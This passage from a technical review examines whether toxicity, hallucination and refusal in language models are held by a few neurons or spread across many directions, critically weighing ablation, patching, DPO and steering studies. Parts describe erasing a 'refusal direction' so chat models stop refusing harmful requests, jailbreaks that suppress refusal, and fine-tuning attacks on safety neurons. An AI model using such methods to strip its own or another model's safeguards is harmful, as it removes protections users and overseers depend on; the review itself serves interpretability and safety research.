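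The resampling result is less damaging than it looks, because the selection is far from random even though it does not produce exactly the same list each time. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the threshold of 0.7 is very strict for small sets. Two sets of four neurons that differ by a single neuron have an overlap of 3/5, which is below the threshold. An overlap of 0.47 between sets of ten means that about six neurons reappear, whereas random selection would almost never produce even one repeat.

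The neuron sets found with TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, those found with TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and those found with BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Even so, the classifier trained on NQ-Open worked well on BioASQ. Given one correct and one hallucinated answer, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time. Two sets with no neurons in common can therefore carry much of the same information.

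Intervening had a small effect. Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and zeroing seven in MedGemma 4B lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both changes were statistically significant, so the neurons influence the answers. But zeroing random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, to 48.2%, only one percentage point above the result for the selected neurons. On BioASQ, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy to 50.4%.

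Both zeroing and doubling these neurons' activations lowered accuracy. This also fits poorly with the claim that the neurons cause hallucinations, because zeroing them should then make answers more accurate. One possible reason is that the method also selects neurons associated with correct answers. Another is that changing the activations damaged the model generally, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they did not test for.

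### Substitutes or links in a chain

Two sets with few neurons in common may be substitutes for each other, or they may carry out successive steps of the same computation. Suppose that neurons in early layers detect a harmful request and neurons in late layers use that signal to produce a refusal. If one method found the early neurons and another found the late ones, the sets would not overlap at all. Yet ablating either set would stop the model from refusing, and neither could replace the other. This may partly explain why Zhao, Zhang and colleagues located safety in early layers of Llama-2, while Chen and colleagues located it mostly in deep ones.

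Overlap scores cannot distinguish these cases, but ablating one set at a time can. Substitutes behave like the neurons in the OR model, and links in a chain behave like those in the AND model. Li and colleagues measured only which components the methods selected, and they describe their results as a diagnosis of consistency, not as a refutation of the effects the methods have demonstrated.

In both cases, if the selected parameters are frozen during further training, the other set can still change. Li and colleagues note that the evidence on freezing is mixed. Two of the studies whose methods they tested, including one by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, found that freezing preserves safety, while Wei and colleagues found that it does not prevent fine-tuning attacks.

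## Is toxicity held in a few neurons or spread across many?

Some neurons promote toxic words, and amplifying a few of them can make a model more toxic. But disabling hundreds of them leaves most of the toxicity in place, so much of it must come from elsewhere. The neurons that write toxic content to the residual stream can also differ from those that change when a model is trained to be less toxic, because training can reduce toxicity without altering the neurons that write it.

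### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic text in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe on the final layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, to separate toxic from non-toxic comments. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then compared its direction with every neuron's value vector and took the 128 vectors with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

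Many of these vectors promote offensive words, and different vectors promote different kinds. One neuron in layer 19 promotes swear words and "garbage", while one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

To check that the vectors affect the model's output, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one vector from the final residual stream while the model continued 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API.

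| Vector subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Value vector of the layer-19 neuron | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Main direction shared by the 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |

Subtracting a neuron's value vector differs from ablating the neuron, because the amount subtracted was the same whether or not the neuron had fired. The result shows that moving the residual stream away from a toxic direction reduces toxicity, whichever neurons added the toxic content.

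### How DPO bypasses the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. This lowered its toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every parameter they compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons' average activation, however, fell.

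Their explanation is that DPO shifts the residual stream before it reaches those neurons. If small changes in earlier layers add a shift δ to the stream x, its dot product with a neuron's input vector kᵢ becomes

kᵢ · (x + δ) = kᵢ · x + kᵢ · δ

Suppose kᵢ · x is 1 and kᵢ · δ is −1.2. The neuron's input then falls from 1 to −0.2, and the neuron almost stops firing even though its own weights haven't changed.

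The shift comes from many neurons. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation, not zero. DPO moved most value vectors in the layers just before the toxic neuron slightly in the direction opposite to δ. Multiplying these changes by the small negative activations produced contributions towards δ. So even the original study described the change in training as distributed, and claimed only that the neurons that trigger toxic output are a small set.

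The most striking evidence for that claim comes from an experiment that reversed the effect of DPO. Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons, 0.007% of the model's total, by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and perplexity did not increase. But a tenfold increase can push neurons far beyond their usual activations, so the experiment shows that seven neurons can make the model toxic, not that they produced most of its original toxicity or that DPO worked by reducing their activations.

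### How much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works by dampening toxic neurons, dampening them by the same amount in the original model should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Yang and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of pairs, then averaged each neuron's activation over the 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. In the original model, they patched these post-DPO averages into the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. They scored the continuations with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic.

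In GPT-2, patching lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The share of DPO's effect that the toxic neurons explain is

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 24%

| Model | Original | 256 neurons patched | DPO | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
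| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Yang and colleagues also give 0.221 for Mistral after DPO, which would raise its share to 18%.

A repeat of the test covered only the toxic neurons with at least one toxic word among the ten tokens they promote most. GPT-2 had 59 of these neurons, which explained 20% of DPO's effect. Llama's 7 explained 2%, Gemma's 3 explained 0.4% and Mistral's 14 explained 0.6%.

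The toxic neurons therefore explain only a minority of the effect in every model, but in two models they contribute far more than typical neurons. In GPT-2, the 256 toxic neurons are 0.26% of the total but explain 24% of the effect, about 90 times their share if every neuron contributed equally. In Mistral, they explain about 300 times their equal share. The differences in Llama and Gemma are less than 0.01 and could easily be noise. A test on 256 random neurons would help to settle this, but the study reports none.

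The patch is also close to mean ablation, because it fixes each patched neuron at one activation for every prompt and token. If a neuron fires strongly only just before a swear word, fixing it at its average would remove those peaks even if DPO had not affected the neuron. Patching in the original model's own averages would show how much of the 24% comes from losing this variation rather than from DPO's changes.

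### The four neuron groups

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron writes along the toxic direction after DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ − m′ᵢv′ᵢ) · w / ‖w‖

Here w is the probe's weight vector, mᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's average activation and value vector before DPO, and m′ᵢ and v′ᵢ are the same quantities afterwards. A positive Δᵢ means the neuron pushes less towards toxicity after DPO.

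Since the value vectors barely change, Δᵢ is approximately the fall in a neuron's activation multiplied by its value vector's component along the toxic direction. A toxic-aligned neuron with a component of 0.2 gets Δᵢ = 0.06 if its activation falls from 1.0 to 0.7. An anti-toxic neuron with a component of −0.2 gets the same Δᵢ if its activation rises from −0.1 to 0.2. Anti-toxic neurons can matter for toxicity because a negative activation reverses the value vector, and some of these vectors promote swear words when reversed.

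The researchers took every neuron with a positive Δᵢ and divided them by alignment and by the sign of their activation before DPO.

| Alignment | Activation before DPO | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Toxic | Negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
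| Neurons in all four groups | | 57,501 | 239,460 | 123,898 | 238,236 |

Together the groups contain about half of all neurons in the three larger models and 58% in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues patched in one group at a time, keeping the earlier groups patched. The table gives the toxicity scores.

| Patched so far | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
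| Toxic, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Plus toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Plus anti-toxic, positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups reproduces 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeds it in GPT-2 (121%) and Mistral (117%). It also does slightly more damage than DPO. In every model, continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the real text after patching than after DPO.

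The effects of patching different sets of neurons don't add up. In Mistral, patching the group of about 71,000 toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations lowered toxicity by only 0.005, while patching the 256 toxic neurons lowered it by 0.052. The 256 may not all belong to the larger group, since some may have negative activations or write more toxicity after DPO. Still, the "share explained" by a set is not a fixed portion of toxicity that belongs to it.

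### Testing the distributed account

Two kinds of alignment and two signs of activation always give four combinations, so the existence of four groups is not a discovery about the models. It also follows from the formula that toxic-aligned neurons in these groups become less active and anti-toxic ones more active, because a neuron that did the opposite would have a negative Δᵢ.

Random changes alone would put about half of all neurons in the four groups, and the actual figures are 52% to 58%. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between how much a neuron's activation shifted and how closely its value vector aligned with the probe, and they describe the shifts as largely random. This counts against the idea that DPO targets toxic neurons, but it also makes the four groups a less convincing explanation of what DPO does.

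Patching half the neurons is a weak test of sufficiency because the patched-in activations come from a model that is already less toxic. The circular selection of the groups is a separate problem.

One control partly answers these objections. When the researchers patched the neurons that write more along the toxic direction after DPO, toxicity rose to 0.853 in GPT-2, 0.536 in Llama, 0.686 in Gemma and 0.611 in Mistral. If patching any half of the network lowered toxicity through general damage, patching this half should have lowered it too. So the sign of Δᵢ predicts which way a large group of neurons pushes the output.

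In a second experiment, which used no post-DPO activations, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The scores fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, which matches or beats DPO. When they replaced the probe with the average embedding of five swear words minus that of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace", the scores were between 0.239 and 0.318.

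Such small changes can have a large effect if they are coordinated across many neurons. Suppose 250,000 neurons each contribute 1 unit along the toxic direction, with random signs. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 500 in one direction or the other. If every neuron then shifts by 0.01 in the same direction, the total moves by 2,500.

This shows that a distributed edit can reduce toxicity, but not that DPO works this way. The patching results are also puzzling, because fixing half of a model's neurons at constant values should do considerable damage, yet Llama's log perplexity stayed at 1.94. Eswar and colleagues found that zeroing a random 30% of neuron rows destroyed the same model. Mean ablation is gentler than zeroing, but the difference in damage is large enough to add to the need for the missing control, which is patching with averages from before DPO.

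The training data also limit both studies. Lee and colleagues produced the toxic half of each pair by steering GPT-2 with their probe, and Yang and colleagues used pairs from the same source. These pairs probably differ more along the probe's direction than ordinary toxic and non-toxic texts do. Training on human-written examples might change different neurons.

These objections mostly concern the claim that the four groups explain DPO. The claim that a few hundred toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO is better supported.

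### More than one toxic direction

A single probe may miss some kinds of toxicity. Yang and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 by extracting three perpendicular directions from 128 toxic value vectors. One direction promotes strong swear words, one mild insults and one sexual terms. For 74.7% of neurons, the value vector pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from at least one other. They concluded that they could not form coherent groups of neurons using all three directions.

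This figure is almost exactly what chance would produce. Three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, so random value vectors would conflict in 75% of cases. Most neurons seem to have no consistent relationship with toxicity, and the slightly positive dot product that gets a neuron labeled "toxic-aligned" is weak evidence about its role.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, describe toxicity as a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions. They ran pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, subtracted the activations of one from the other, and removed the part that pointed along the average non-toxic activation. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of the remaining differences, and kept two in GPT-2 Medium and ten in larger models.

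To remove the subspace, they edited every value vector in the model's upper layers. With two perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length one, the new vector is

v_new = v − (u₁ · v)u₁ − (u₂ · v)u₂

The edited neurons can still fire, but they can no longer write along u₁ or u₂. In GPT-2, the edit lowered the toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%, compared with 36.4% for DPO, and raised perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5. The edit used 500 sentence pairs and DPO used 2,000.

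On this account, toxicity is compact in that it involves only two directions in a 1,024-dimensional stream, but spread out in that almost every neuron in the edited layers writes at least a little along them. More than half of the toxicity also remained after the edit, which did not alter the attention layers or the lower feed-forward layers.

Uppaal and colleagues also showed why a low toxicity score is not enough. When they skipped the step that protects the average non-toxic activation, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

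Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a stronger control in *Projecting Out the Malice*. They combined toxic directions from different layers into one subspace, removed it throughout much of the model, and compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size.

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxic subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 0.462 |
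| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 0.413 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 0.414 |

Removing random subspaces raised perplexity at least as much as removing the toxic one, so general damage to the model does not explain the reduction in toxicity. But Duan and colleagues selected directions by how many words each promoted from a list of bad words, so the result mainly concerns explicit language and is weaker evidence about hostility expressed in polite words.

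### Writing toxic words and changing in training

The share-explained calculation is about training. Identifying the neurons that produce toxic content requires ablating them in a model that has not had safety training. Duan and colleagues zeroed the 500 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe, and the toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. In contrast, multiplying toxic neurons' positive activations by ten raised toxicity rapidly. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that toxicity sometimes rebounds as more neurons are suppressed.

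The two results are compatible because amplifying the neurons can make them add toxic content that they normally would not. The weak effect of ablation is also a reason to expect less from methods such as *SGM* (2025), which dampens toxic neurons during generation.

Duan and colleagues explain the small fall by arguing that non-toxic value vectors can combine to reconstruct toxic content. This could mean that other neurons compensate after the ablation, or that they were already producing much of the toxic content before it. Measuring their contributions before and after the ablation would distinguish the two.

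The 0.08 drop in GPT-2 is about the same as the drop Yang and colleagues found when they set 256 toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. The studies scored different lengths of text, so the match may be a coincidence. But if silencing the toxic neurons completely reduces toxicity no more than dampening them as DPO does, most of the remaining toxicity must come from elsewhere.

Changing a neuron's weights is also different from changing its activation. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) argue that DPO's weight updates are sparse because a small number of training pairs determine most of the update, and because the preferred and rejected answers have opposite effects on many weights, which cancel out. Their derivation treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. Experiments on GPT-2 and three models with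 7 to 9 billion parameters confirmed both kinds of sparsity.

This is consistent with the widespread activation shifts that Yang and colleagues found. If training changed only a few weights in layer 5, every neuron in later layers would still receive slightly different input from the residual stream, so thousands of activations could shift. Sparse weight updates therefore do not imply that toxicity sits in a few neurons.

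Uppaal and colleagues found that DPO's first update to the value vectors overlaps with the toxic subspace they identified much more than a random update would. So training can shift the value vectors consistently along a few directions even if the changes to individual neurons look random.

### When no single unit has an effect

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, compared layers, parts of layers and smaller units in Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of requests such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" and the same request with "book". While the model processed the harmful request, they patched in one component's activations from the harmless one. They define the component's indirect effect as

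indirect effect = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

Each P is the model's set of next-token probabilities, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all tokens. If the two requests start 1.2 apart and patching reduces the distance to 1.0, the effect is 0.2.

Late layers had clear positive effects, as did late feed-forward blocks, whose effects were about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most attention blocks had effects close to zero. The smallest units, which the researchers call neurons, had no statistically significant effect. The researchers conclude that harmful behaviour depends on "a highly sparse set of neurons".

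The researchers found that no single neuron stood out when patched, which is what we would expect if thousands of neurons each contributed a little. If a few neurons controlled the behaviour, patching one of them should have a noticeable effect, while patching most others should have none. An effect of 0.15 spread evenly over 1,000 neurons would be 0.00015 per neuron, and the plotted averages are on the order of 0.0001.

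However, the averages do not prove that the effect is distributed, because one unit with an effect of 0.15 and 999 with none would have the same average. Ruling this out would require knowing the largest individual effects. Some units might also matter only in combination, as in the OR model.

The "neurons" in this study are slices of the vector that the feed-forward block writes to the residual stream, for example two entries at a time, so they are not hidden units either. Every hidden unit in the layer can contribute to each slice, so a slice with a large effect would not identify a small set of hidden units. The measure also picks up any difference between the two requests, including the change of topic from bombs to books. In one example, patching changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", which is neither a refusal nor obviously harmful. The study therefore provides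 weak evidence about harmful compliance and even weaker evidence about toxic language.

### Attention heads and toxicity

Attention heads, as well as feed-forward neurons, could be a source of toxic text. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims to isolate a minimal set of attention heads that are necessary and sufficient for toxicity. It ranks heads by an estimated "probability of necessity and sufficiency", the probability that the text would be toxic with a given feature and non-toxic without it. It estimates this from recorded activations and toxicity labels, using a linear model and a correction for shared influences such as topic, so the ranking itself involves no intervention on the heads.

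In one experiment, researchers ablated the top attention heads in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024, and let the model continue texts about minority groups. For comparison, they ablated heads chosen by how accurately a probe could detect toxicity from their activations.

| Heads ablated | Toxicity, causal ranking | Perplexity | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
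| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

Toxicity fell steadily when the causal ranking was used to choose components, while the probe ranking reduced toxicity less and did more damage. This is further evidence that components whose activations reveal toxicity need not be the ones that cause it.

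Ablating 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total, lowered toxicity by only 16.4%, so these heads are not necessary for most of the toxic output. The drop of 0.041 is only slightly larger than the reported variation in the intact model's score (±0.034). Perplexity also rose by 24%, so general damage to the model may have contributed to the drop. Wang and colleagues did not ablate random heads for comparison.

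The steering experiment, which added a vector to heads' outputs to push them away from toxicity, did use random heads as a control. Steering the 36 top-ranked heads lowered toxicity by 30.9%, while steering 36 random heads lowered it by 2.1%, so the top-ranked heads are clearly better places to intervene. But steering can suppress toxic content that other components produced, so this result doesn't show that these heads are the main source of toxicity or that they could produce it on their own.

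## Is refusal better described by neurons or by directions?

A direction compactly describes how researchers can switch refusal on and off in most of the chat models tested. It does not identify the neurons responsible, because five neurons or every neuron in the model could write the same direction. In two models with a detailed breakdown, attention layers wrote more of the refusal signal than feed-forward neurons did. In at least one other model, no single direction that a researcher tried accounted for refusal.

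### Measuring the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the instruction and the reply. These tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so any difference in the stream there comes from the instruction. At a given layer and token, let μ_H be the average stream over the harmful instructions and μ_S the average over the harmless ones. The difference of means is

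r = μ_H − μ_S

Dividing r by its length ‖r‖ gives the unit-length direction r̂. The harmful and harmless averages of r̂ · x differ by exactly ‖r‖.

Each combination of layer and token gives a different r, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on another 32 instructions of each kind and ran their main tests on other datasets.

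To test whether the direction is necessary, they set r̂ · x to zero at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The intact models refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, the models largely stopped refusing and produced unsafe answers. To test whether the direction is sufficient, they added r to the stream at one layer and every token while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models then refused these instructions. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

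Since μ_S + r = μ_H, adding r moves the average harmless stream to the average harmful stream. That makes the result more convincing than one obtained by an arbitrary change, such as multiplying activations by ten. But the test shows only that the direction can trigger refusal, not that it could produce a refusal by itself.

### One direction, five neurons or six thousand

Because the residual stream is a sum of what the layers write, r is a sum as well. Let Δmᵢ be neuron i's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. Then

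‖r‖ = Δm₁(r̂ · v₁) + Δm₂(r̂ · v₂) + … + Δmₙ(r̂ · vₙ) + A

The neurons are those in the layers before the point where r was measured, and A is the corresponding difference in what the attention layers write. The initial token representation drops out because the token is the same on every prompt. (Some models rescale each layer's output before adding it, which puts an extra factor in each term.)

Suppose ‖r‖ is 10 in two models and attention contributes 4 in both. The table shows two ways neurons could contribute the other 6.

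| | Concentrated model | Spread model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that contribute | 5 | 6,000 |
| Change in each activation, Δmᵢ | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Value vector's component along r̂ | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Contribution of each neuron | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| Total from neurons | 6 | 6 |
| Difference removed by ablating the top five | 6 | 0.005 |
| Difference removed by erasing the direction | 10 | 10 |

Arditi and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish a model that concentrates the refusal direction in a few neurons from one that spreads it across many, because erasing the direction has the same effect in both. Ablating five neurons removes most of the difference in the concentrated model but almost none of it in the spread one.

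Inspecting value vectors would not identify the neurons in the spread model. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.016 (1/√4,096) along any given direction, so a component of 0.01 is no larger than chance would produce.

Real contributions also differ in sign. If some neurons add 50 along r̂ and others subtract 44, the total is still 6, and a few strong neurons could supply more than 100% of it. Any count of "the neurons that write the refusal direction" therefore depends on the counting rule, such as adding up the largest contributions until they reach 80% of the total.

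### Few dimensions, many places

One direction out of 4,096 is 0.02% of the residual stream's dimensions. Refusal is low-dimensional in this sense, but it is not sparse in neurons or confined to one part of the network. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction twice in every layer, after the attention layer and after the feed-forward layer, which sets 64 numbers at each token in a 32-layer model. Chen and colleagues' patch sets far more, overwriting 20,000 activations at each token. But erasing the direction affects many more neurons than the patch does, because in Llama-3-8B all 458,752 neurons lose any influence they had through that direction.

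Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, examined how many of these places matter. In each of four models, they chose one layer and searched the attention and feed-forward blocks before it for a small group whose outputs accounted for the effect of erasing the direction from the whole stream at that layer. The groups contained 10 to 13 blocks, 28% to 48% of those available. Erasing the direction from the outputs of these blocks alone had 88% to 101% of the full effect, while erasing it from the outputs of all the other blocks had 2% to 35%.

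A block is much larger than a neuron. The group in Qwen3-4B includes seven feed-forward blocks of 9,728 neurons each, or 68,096 neurons. Siu and colleagues call their groups sufficient because intervening on them is enough to stop refusals. For claims about neurons, the equivalent result would be evidence of necessity, because it shows that refusals stop when the blocks no longer write along the direction.

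The selected blocks supplied 50% to 63% of the direction. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions in all four models, while feed-forward blocks made smaller ones spread over more layers. In Qwen3-4B, two feed-forward blocks pushed against refusal on average, yet the intervention was less effective when it left out either one. The sign of a component's average contribution therefore does not reliably predict the effect of intervening on it.

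Siu and colleagues also describe the direction as sparse in the stream's entries, because 51% to 54% of them contain 95% of its squared length. But a random vector with normally distributed entries would be about as sparse, with 95% of its squared length in the largest 55%. As a control, they rotated the direction at random and found that it then had almost no effect. This is expected whichever entries one keeps, because the rotated direction no longer points towards refusal. Neither result is evidence that refusal is concentrated in a few entries.

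*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traces refusal in OLMo-3-7B to individual attention heads. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total score, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward layers supplied 38% of what the model wrote along the refusal direction just before its reply, and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. A complete list of the feed-forward neurons that write refusal would therefore account for less than half of what these two models write directly along that direction. Neurons can influence refusal more than this, because neurons in early layers also affect what the heads copy.

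### Scoring neurons by what they write

Chu and colleagues use a refusal direction to choose safety neurons, which connects the two accounts. To find the direction, they take pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", average the residual stream over the tokens of each reply rather than the prompt, and subtract one average from the other. They then score each neuron by multiplying its average activation on the reply to the harmful request by the dot product of its value vector with this direction.

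The score uses the activation itself, not the difference Δmᵢ. It would therefore rank neuron A above neuron B in the earlier ablation example, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' importance score would, although B separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and A hardly does. Chu and colleagues' direction also reflects every way a refusal differs from a set of instructions, such as being written in the first person. As with the neurons from *Perturbation Probing*, a high score may mean a neuron helps word the refusal.

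Chu and colleagues zeroed the top 1%, 2% and 3% of neurons and measured how strongly a separate group of attention heads then wrote along the refusal direction. This contribution fell, and by more than when they zeroed the heads that detect harmful words. In Llama-3-8B, 3% is about 13,800 neurons. The outcome is close to the selection criterion, because they chose both the neurons and the heads for writing along the same direction. Counting refusals would be a more independent test.

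Another study measured alignment in the weights, without running the model. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared value vectors with refusal directions in QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They had selected 30,000 neurons because their activations changed when the model's reasoning mentioned being tested. They called a neuron strongly aligned if the absolute cosine similarity between its value vector and its layer's refusal direction was in the top 0.1% for that layer. Of the 30,000 neurons, 111 met this criterion.

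Chance alone would produce about 30 strongly aligned neurons, and random sets drawn from the same layers averaged about 27. The selected neurons include roughly four times as many as expected. But we can infer little from this about how many neurons write the refusal direction, because the criterion fixes the total number of strongly aligned neurons in advance, at about 1,770 in a model with 64 layers of 27,648 neurons.

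The other neurons are also relevant. The average absolute cosine across all 30,000 neurons was 0.0128, compared with 0.0120 for random neurons. These alignments are tiny, but their absolute values add up to 384. Even if the 111 strongly aligned neurons averaged 0.1 each, they would contribute only 11, or 3%. Whether the weak alignments reinforce or cancel each other depends on the neurons' activations, which cosines between weights don't measure.

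### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions with two properties. Adding more of such a direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and erasing it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones unchanged.

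They found whole regions of directions with these properties. Each region is a cone, the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular to one another. Cones of up to five dimensions worked to some extent in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions sampled from the cone had weak effects, especially in smaller models.

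A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the model refuses whenever w · x exceeds 3, where w = (0.71, 0.71), and a harmful request gives x = (3, 3). Then w · x is about 4.2, so the model refuses. Erasing the direction (1, 0) changes x to (0, 3) and lowers w · x to 2.1, so the model no longer refuses. Erasing (0, 1) or any direction between the two also stops the refusal. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, although the model uses only w to decide. Eswar and colleagues' nearly separate sets of rows could likewise act on one shared decision.

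Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that perpendicular directions may not be independent. They trained a direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction and found that erasing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if erasing either leaves the residual stream's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

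Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal more than random ones did, although each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing more of these directions at once removed more refusals, and erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the difference-of-means direction alone. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms.

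The evidence for several independent signals is stronger than the evidence for several mechanisms. In the two-dimensional example, erasing both directions also has a larger effect than erasing one, because both contribute to the same decision. The search may also have found directions that the model rarely uses, as Wang and Veitch's trained edits did. Partly to address this, Wollschläger and colleagues checked that changes to the prompt alone could weaken one of their independent directions. They acknowledge that they trained every direction on the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. They used the difference of means to help generate some of those replies.

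### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues found the "refusal direction" by comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, not refused instructions with answered ones. Since the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions, this comparison cannot separate the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse, and the direction may represent the former despite its name.

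According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction's own tokens and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. The two directions had separable effects. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing but still represented the request as harmful.

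Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, report a similar separation between harm and refusal in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Each token in such a model passes through only a few of its many feed-forward subnetworks. They computed a harm direction from harmful and benign prompts, and a refusal direction from replies that refused and replies that complied. The absolute cosine similarity between these directions was at most 0.10 at every layer.

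They then added the harm direction at one layer for every token the model generated. This turned 65% of its compliant answers to harmful prompts into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length, and caused refusals on only 4% of benign prompts. Adding the refusal direction produced at most one refusal in five attempts, too few attempts to measure its effect well. In this model, the harm direction reliably caused refusals, although it was not the direction that best distinguished them from answers.

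Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at one layer during a single pass through the network. This made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers and had disappeared by the output. The harm signal seems to lead to refusal gradually, over many generated tokens.

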